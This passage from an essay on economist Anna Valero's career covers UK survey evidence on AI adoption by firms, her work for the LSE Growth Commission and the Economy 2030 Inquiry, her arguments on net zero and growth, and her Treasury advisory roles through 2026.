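| CEP-CBI | May 2024 | About 400 firms, unweighted | 25% (had invested) |
| Technopolis | February–May 2025 | 3,500 businesses | 16% |
| Davis et al. | November 2025–January 2026 | Senior executives | 71% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | Published March 2026 | Mostly small and medium-sized firms | 54% |
| ONS, businesses | June 2026 | Businesses with 10 or more staff | 35% |
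| ONS, workers | May–June 2026 | Employed and self-employed people | 55% |

Survey estimates of AI adoption differ partly because the questions differ. A survey that asks executives whether their firm uses AI can count a firm where only one department does, while a survey that asks about specific technologies or business functions may give a lower figure. Staff also use AI tools on their own initiative, sometimes without their employer knowing, which may be why more workers than businesses report using AI.

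AI adoption also varies with firm size. In June 2026 the rate was 49% among businesses with at least 250 staff and 28% among those with fewer than ten. The gap had been growing. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge found that adoption by large firms rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, while adoption by small firms reached 26%. The share of firms using AI can therefore be much lower than the share of workers those firms employ. For example, if one firm has 910 staff, nine have ten each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but they employ 91% of workers.

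The CEP-CBI figure looks reasonable for its date and type of sample. The British Chambers of Commerce, a business organisation like the CBI, also found a rate of 25% in 2024. In an official survey, ONS (2025) found that 9% of firms had used AI in 2023 and projected from their plans that 22% would in 2024. The 22% projection is close to the CEP-CBI result, although firms don't always carry out their plans.

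Most adopters still use AI in a limited way. Of AI-using businesses with ten or more staff, 10% told the ONS that they used it extensively, and 15% said that more than half of their employees used it in their daily work. The average adopter used 1.6 types of AI technology, up from 1.4 in 2023. Adoption varied by industry, from 13% in construction to 58% in information and communication.

Management may help explain which firms adopt AI. *More than plug and play* (2026), which followed UK firms over time, found that management practices predict AI adoption in ways that they don't predict the adoption of other technologies. This fits Valero's earlier argument that skills, management and technology are worth more together, but it doesn't establish that management practices cause firms to adopt AI.

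The effect on productivity is still uncertain. In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, Batten (2026) found some indication in UK industry data that AI is contributing to productivity growth. But an industry average can't show whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that improved. In 2021, Valero and her co-authors proposed matching the answers to their survey with other data on the same firms, which would test this more directly.

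## Growth commissions, net zero reports and Treasury advice

Valero has done most of her policy work as part of a group. She has run research for one commission, sat on the steering group of another and advised a Chancellor in private. Published reports rarely show which member of a group argued for what, so it's hard to credit her with particular proposals unless her name is on the paper.

### The LSE Growth Commission

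The LSE Growth Commission, a panel of academics and business people that LSE had set up to advise on the UK economy, published its second report, *UK Growth*, in February 2017, eight months after the Brexit referendum. The panel had twelve commissioners, and Tim Besley, Stephen Machin and Nicholas Stern chaired it. The report lists Valero, who hadn't yet finished her doctorate, among the staff as one of three research directors. She presumably had a large part in assembling the evidence, but the recommendations are the commissioners' own.

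The commissioners estimated that UK workers were about 30% less productive on average than those in the US, Germany and France. They thought the tax system made this worse by favouring spending on buildings and machines over spending on staff. They proposed a tax credit for training, similar to the existing one for research and development. With a 20% credit, for example, a £10,000 course would cost the employer £8,000. The credit would also partly compensate employers for the risk that newly trained workers leave for a competitor, which further discourages training.

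On industrial strategy, a government plan to raise investment and growth in chosen sectors, the commissioners focused more on how governments make decisions than on which sectors they pick. They called the existing policy "opaque, unaccountable and changeable". A company deciding whether to build a factory has to think 20 years ahead, so a subsidy that may not survive the next election is worth little to it. The commissioners wanted a law or other lasting mandate, published rules for when the state should support a sector, an independent body to oversee the policy, and an annual report on what each decision cost and achieved. They modelled these proposals on the reforms of monetary and competition policy in the late 1990s and on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which was created in 2010 and produces the government's official forecasts.

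The commissioners also recommended more skilled immigration, a new infrastructure bank and a trade deal with the EU that prioritised services. *UK Growth* (2017), LSE's own summary, adds that closing the gap between men and women in the workforce could raise growth.

### The Economy 2030 Inquiry

The Resolution Foundation and CEP ran a larger project, the Economy 2030 Inquiry, from 2021 to 2023, with funding from the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that supports social research. Its commissioners included the economist Dani Rodrik, the trade union leader Frances O'Grady and Carolyn Fairbairn, a former head of the CBI. Valero sat on the steering group and did a good deal of the research. CEP's *Economy 2030 Inquiry*, a list of the project's publications, includes 14 items that she co-authored, though some look like shorter versions of the same study.

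The inquiry concluded that the UK had invested too little for a long time. According to the Resolution Foundation's *The final report of The Economy 2030 Inquiry*, UK companies had invested 20% less than those in the US, France and Germany since 2005, at a cost of 4% of GDP. Public investment in the average OECD country was nearly 50% higher than in the UK. The inquiry recommended raising public investment to 3% of GDP, building on the UK's strength in services, and helping the large cities outside London. All of those cities in England had below-average productivity.

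The inquiry projected that better physical and human capital could make GDP 7% higher after 15 years than otherwise, according to a summary by LSE researchers and their Resolution Foundation colleagues. That is less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year, but it would still be a large gain given the UK's recent record, even after the ONS revised that record upwards in 2026.

Valero's own views are easier to see in *Beyond boosterism* (Brandily, Distefano and colleagues, 2023), a report she co-wrote for the inquiry. It examines why UK businesses invest so little, and estimates that matching the average of France, Germany and the US since 2008 would have taken extra investment of just over 2% of GDP a year. GDP would then have been nearly 4% higher by 2023, enough to raise average wages by about £1,250 a year.

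The authors thought that many managers had too little reason to plan for the long term. UK pension funds held only 2% of their assets directly in UK shares, and these holdings were spread over many funds. As a result, UK firms had the OECD's lowest share of "blockholders", shareholders with a large enough stake to influence a company's decisions on their own. A fund that owns 0.1% of a company will probably sell if it dislikes the company's plans, but one that owns 10% would find it harder to sell without pushing down the price, so it has more reason to press the managers to invest well.

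Brandily and colleagues therefore proposed merging pension funds, cutting the number of defined-contribution funds by 90% and combining about 100 local government funds into one. They also proposed requiring larger firms to put workers' representatives on their boards.

Planning was another obstacle. About half of business investment is in buildings, but 61% of local authorities had no up-to-date plan, and authorities could refuse a development even if it complied with their plan. Tax policy was unpredictable too, with changes to corporation tax in almost every year since 2010. "Full expensing" lets a firm deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase, and the authors wanted the government to make it permanent. On a £100,000 machine, with a tax rate of 25%, the firm saves £25,000 in the first year rather than over several years.

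These proposals seem sensible to me, but one of the report's statistics is weaker than it looks. The report finds that booms in GDP growth are nine times more likely when investment is also booming. Firms invest more when they expect sales to grow, so some of this link must run from growth to investment.

More investment also has to be paid for. In *The economy 2030 inquiry*, the Nuffield Foundation's account of the project, Alex Beer lists lower household consumption or higher borrowing among the strategy's trade-offs. On the figures in *Beyond boosterism*, the country would have had to find 2% of GDP every year for a gain that built up to 4% over about 15 years. Beer adds that some people at the launch doubted whether any government could deliver change on the scale proposed.

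### Net zero as a source of growth

Valero has argued since at least 2021 that cutting greenhouse gas emissions to net zero can raise productivity as well as protect the climate. *Innovation, growth and the transition to net-zero emissions* (Stern and Valero, 2021) argues for long-term policies that encourage private investment in clean technology, which it says also needs investment in areas such as skills and infrastructure. In 2024 she developed the argument for the UK with Stern, Van Reenen, Dimitri Zenghelis, Esin Serin and Bob Ward in a report for the Grantham Research Institute.

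*Boosting growth and productivity in the United Kingdom* (Zenghelis, Serin and colleagues, 2024) gave several reasons why clean investment could raise growth. Knowledge spills over from one technology to another. A company that designs a better battery keeps only part of the benefit because other firms learn from the design, so companies left to themselves do less research than would be best for the country. Costs also tend to fall as producers gain experience. For example, if every doubling of output cut the cost of a heat pump by 20%, a £10,000 heat pump would cost £8,000 after the first doubling and £6,400 after the second. Each fall would attract more buyers, giving producers more experience.

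Countries that start early may also keep their lead, because suppliers and skilled workers gather where an industry already exists. The authors thought the UK was well placed to do this in some clean technologies. This part of the argument matters most for UK growth, because spillovers alone would justify support for almost any research, and a country can buy cheap solar panels without making them. The UK gains most from clean innovation if it produces things other countries want.

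Zenghelis and colleagues wanted the government to invest an extra 1% of GDP a year, or about £26 billion. They thought this could form part of a total rise in public and private investment of at least 3% of GDP, or £77 billion, with private investors putting in roughly £2 for every extra £1 from the state. They expected clear and stable policy to attract much of this private money, because investors accept a lower return when they trust that the rules won't change. Carbon prices and efficiency standards cost the Treasury little, and a carbon price raises revenue.

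The authors accept that the investment is front-loaded, so its costs come when public debt is already high and borrowing is expensive. They argue that borrowing to build a useful asset is different from borrowing for day-to-day spending, because the asset produces income later. If the investment is well chosen, they argue, the economy grows enough for debt to fall as a share of GDP. They also warn that delay would leave the country with obsolete assets and higher costs.

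The reply is right in principle, but it depends heavily on the investments being "well chosen". Suppose the government borrows £100 at 4% interest and collects 40% of any extra national income in tax. The investment must add £10 a year to GDP to cover its interest. Some projects would do that. Others, such as insulating homes, might never pay for themselves but still be worth doing for other reasons. Zenghelis and colleagues say that nobody can put a precise figure on the overall gain, because a change this large alters the costs that a forecast would start from. That may be true, but it won't reassure a Chancellor who is worried about debt. They also expected interest rates to return eventually to historically low levels, which would make the borrowing much easier to justify.

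The 2024 CEP-CBI survey asked firms about net zero as well as AI. Oliveira-Cunha, Serra-Lorenzo and Valero reported that most firms had so far seen no effect on their performance from the changes they had made for net zero. Among the rest, good and bad effects on turnover, profits and staff numbers roughly balanced. More firms expected gains than losses over the next five to ten years, but the same firms were also optimistic about AI. Over 70% said that saving costs and using resources more efficiently had influenced their decisions.

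### From advisory panels to the Treasury

Valero held several smaller advisory posts before Labour came to power. She sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the previous Chancellor, the Conservative Jeremy Hunt, and on the OBR's advisory panel, the Green Jobs Delivery Group and an economic council for the mayor of South Yorkshire. According to CSaP, she was also a full commissioner on the Urban Futures Commission, which the Royal Society of Arts ran with a group of large UK cities.

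In 2024 she joined Reeves's Council of Economic Advisers, which Van Reenen chaired. She was a special adviser, a temporary appointee who works directly for a minister. Because of her interests outside government, she took no part in higher education policy or funding, the area closest to much of her research. She also took no part in funding and investment decisions that involved the Royal Economic Society's Council.

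Her main known work there was on industrial strategy. HM Treasury's *Chancellor appoints Industrial Strategy adviser* describes her as "extensively involved" in developing and publishing the Industrial Strategy White Paper and the plans for individual sectors. This description comes from a former employer announcing that it was rehiring her, and it doesn't credit her with any particular policy.

The Guardian's *Rachel Reeves seeks economic heavyweights as advisers reduce roles* reported in July 2025 that Valero was about to leave the council. Van Reenen was returning to LSE and cutting his Treasury work from three days a week to one. HM Treasury's *Chancellor appoints growth adviser* (2025) confirmed on 1 September that Van Reenen would stay on as an unpaid adviser for a year. Valero returned on similar terms seven weeks later.

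### The 2025 Industrial Strategy

The Department for Business and Trade published *The UK's Modern Industrial Strategy* (2025) in June, while Valero was still on the council, and issued a further version in November. The strategy focuses on eight sectors: advanced manufacturing, clean energy, creative industries, defence, digital and technologies, financial services, life sciences, and professional and business services. Valero was one of many contributors, who included ministers and officials in several departments.

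Part of the strategy deals with data, which AI developers need in large quantities. HM Treasury's *Terms of reference* for Valero's second post summarises the plans. The government would treat the country's data as an economic asset, make good data easier for companies and public bodies to use, and set rules for valuing and licensing data the public sector owns. It would also extend "Smart Data" schemes, which let customers share the data one company holds about them with another company. The best-known example is open banking, which lets customers give a budgeting app permission to read their bank transactions.

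The strategy also aims to speed up the adoption of technology in the eight sectors. The Treasury asked Valero to find out where the government "might go further" and what had worked in other countries. Her 2024 survey suggests that better information is one place to start, since firms named a lack of it as a bigger obstacle to AI than to other digital technologies.

A substantial criticism of the strategy is that it does too little for the industries where most low-paid people work. In 2017 the Growth Commission wanted an industrial strategy to give priority to low-wage, low-productivity sectors with large workforces, but retail, hospitality and social care are not among the strategy's eight chosen sectors. If those eight produced a third of the country's output and grew one percentage point faster, national growth would rise by about 0.33 points. The rest of the economy could add the same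 amount by growing only half a point faster.

The government argues that it should put its limited money where growth is most likely. When the Treasury announced her return, Valero described the strategy's aims as more investment, faster innovation and good jobs in "high-growth sectors". It may be harder to raise productivity by half a point in thousands of small cafés and care homes than by a full point in a few advanced industries, and other firms can later copy what the leaders do. But that depends on technology spreading to smaller firms, and in Valero's own surveys they were slower than large firms to adopt new digital technologies. I think the government is right to choose sectors, but it would need a separate plan for getting technology into the rest of the economy.

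### Industrial Strategy Adviser, 2025-26

Valero became the Chancellor's Industrial Strategy Adviser on 23 October 2025. The unpaid role was for one day a week until 23 October 2026 and could be extended. She reported to Reeves and could see confidential government papers.

Under her terms of reference, she was to study the strengths of particular industries within the eight sectors and what was holding them back, starting with clean energy and carbon capture, which she had already researched at LSE. She was also to look for ways to support innovation, including the adoption of technology, and to help departments and the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council plan how to monitor and evaluate the strategy. She could also work with officials on making better use of data.

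The evaluation work fits the Growth Commission's 2017 call for governments to publish the costs and effects of their decisions. It also meant Valero was helping to design tests for a policy she had helped to develop. Her knowledge of firm-level data would be useful, but someone with no part in the strategy should judge the results.

On 20 July 2026 John Healey replaced Reeves as Chancellor, and she left the government (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). The new government also merged the science department into the business department. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*, the former ministerial adviser Andy Westwood pointed out that this could give industrial strategy more resources, because the science department's budget was £14 billion a year and the business department's was £4 billion.

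The merger is also the sort of upheaval Valero and her co-authors had complained about. In *Beyond boosterism* they counted nine business secretaries and four versions of the business department since 2010. They proposed a statutory National Growth Board, with powers like those of the Climate Change Committee, to keep growth policy steady when ministers change. Zenghelis and colleagues made a similar proposal in January 2024. But economic policy as a whole may have changed less than the personnel. In *John Healey’s speech* (2026), the Institute for Government judged the move from Reeves to Healey "more continuity than change".

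No exact date for the end of Valero's appointment appears to be public. The Centre for Economic Performance now describes the role in the past tense and dates it only to 2025-26. The Treasury Committee's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists her as a former adviser to Reeves "as Chancellor" at a hearing on 14 October 2026, nine days before her term was due to end. That description would have been accurate from the day Reeves left, even if Valero had stayed on under Healey, so it doesn't show when her appointment ended. Rea's July article, *Who’s who in John Healey’s top political team* (2026), doesn't mention her, but it covers Healey's political staff, and Valero's second post was a direct ministerial appointment outside that group.

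At the October hearing she gave evidence alongside Jim O'Neill, a former Treasury minister, and Peder Beck-Friis, an economist at the investment firm PIMCO. The MPs were examining the economy and the public finances before Healey's first Budget.
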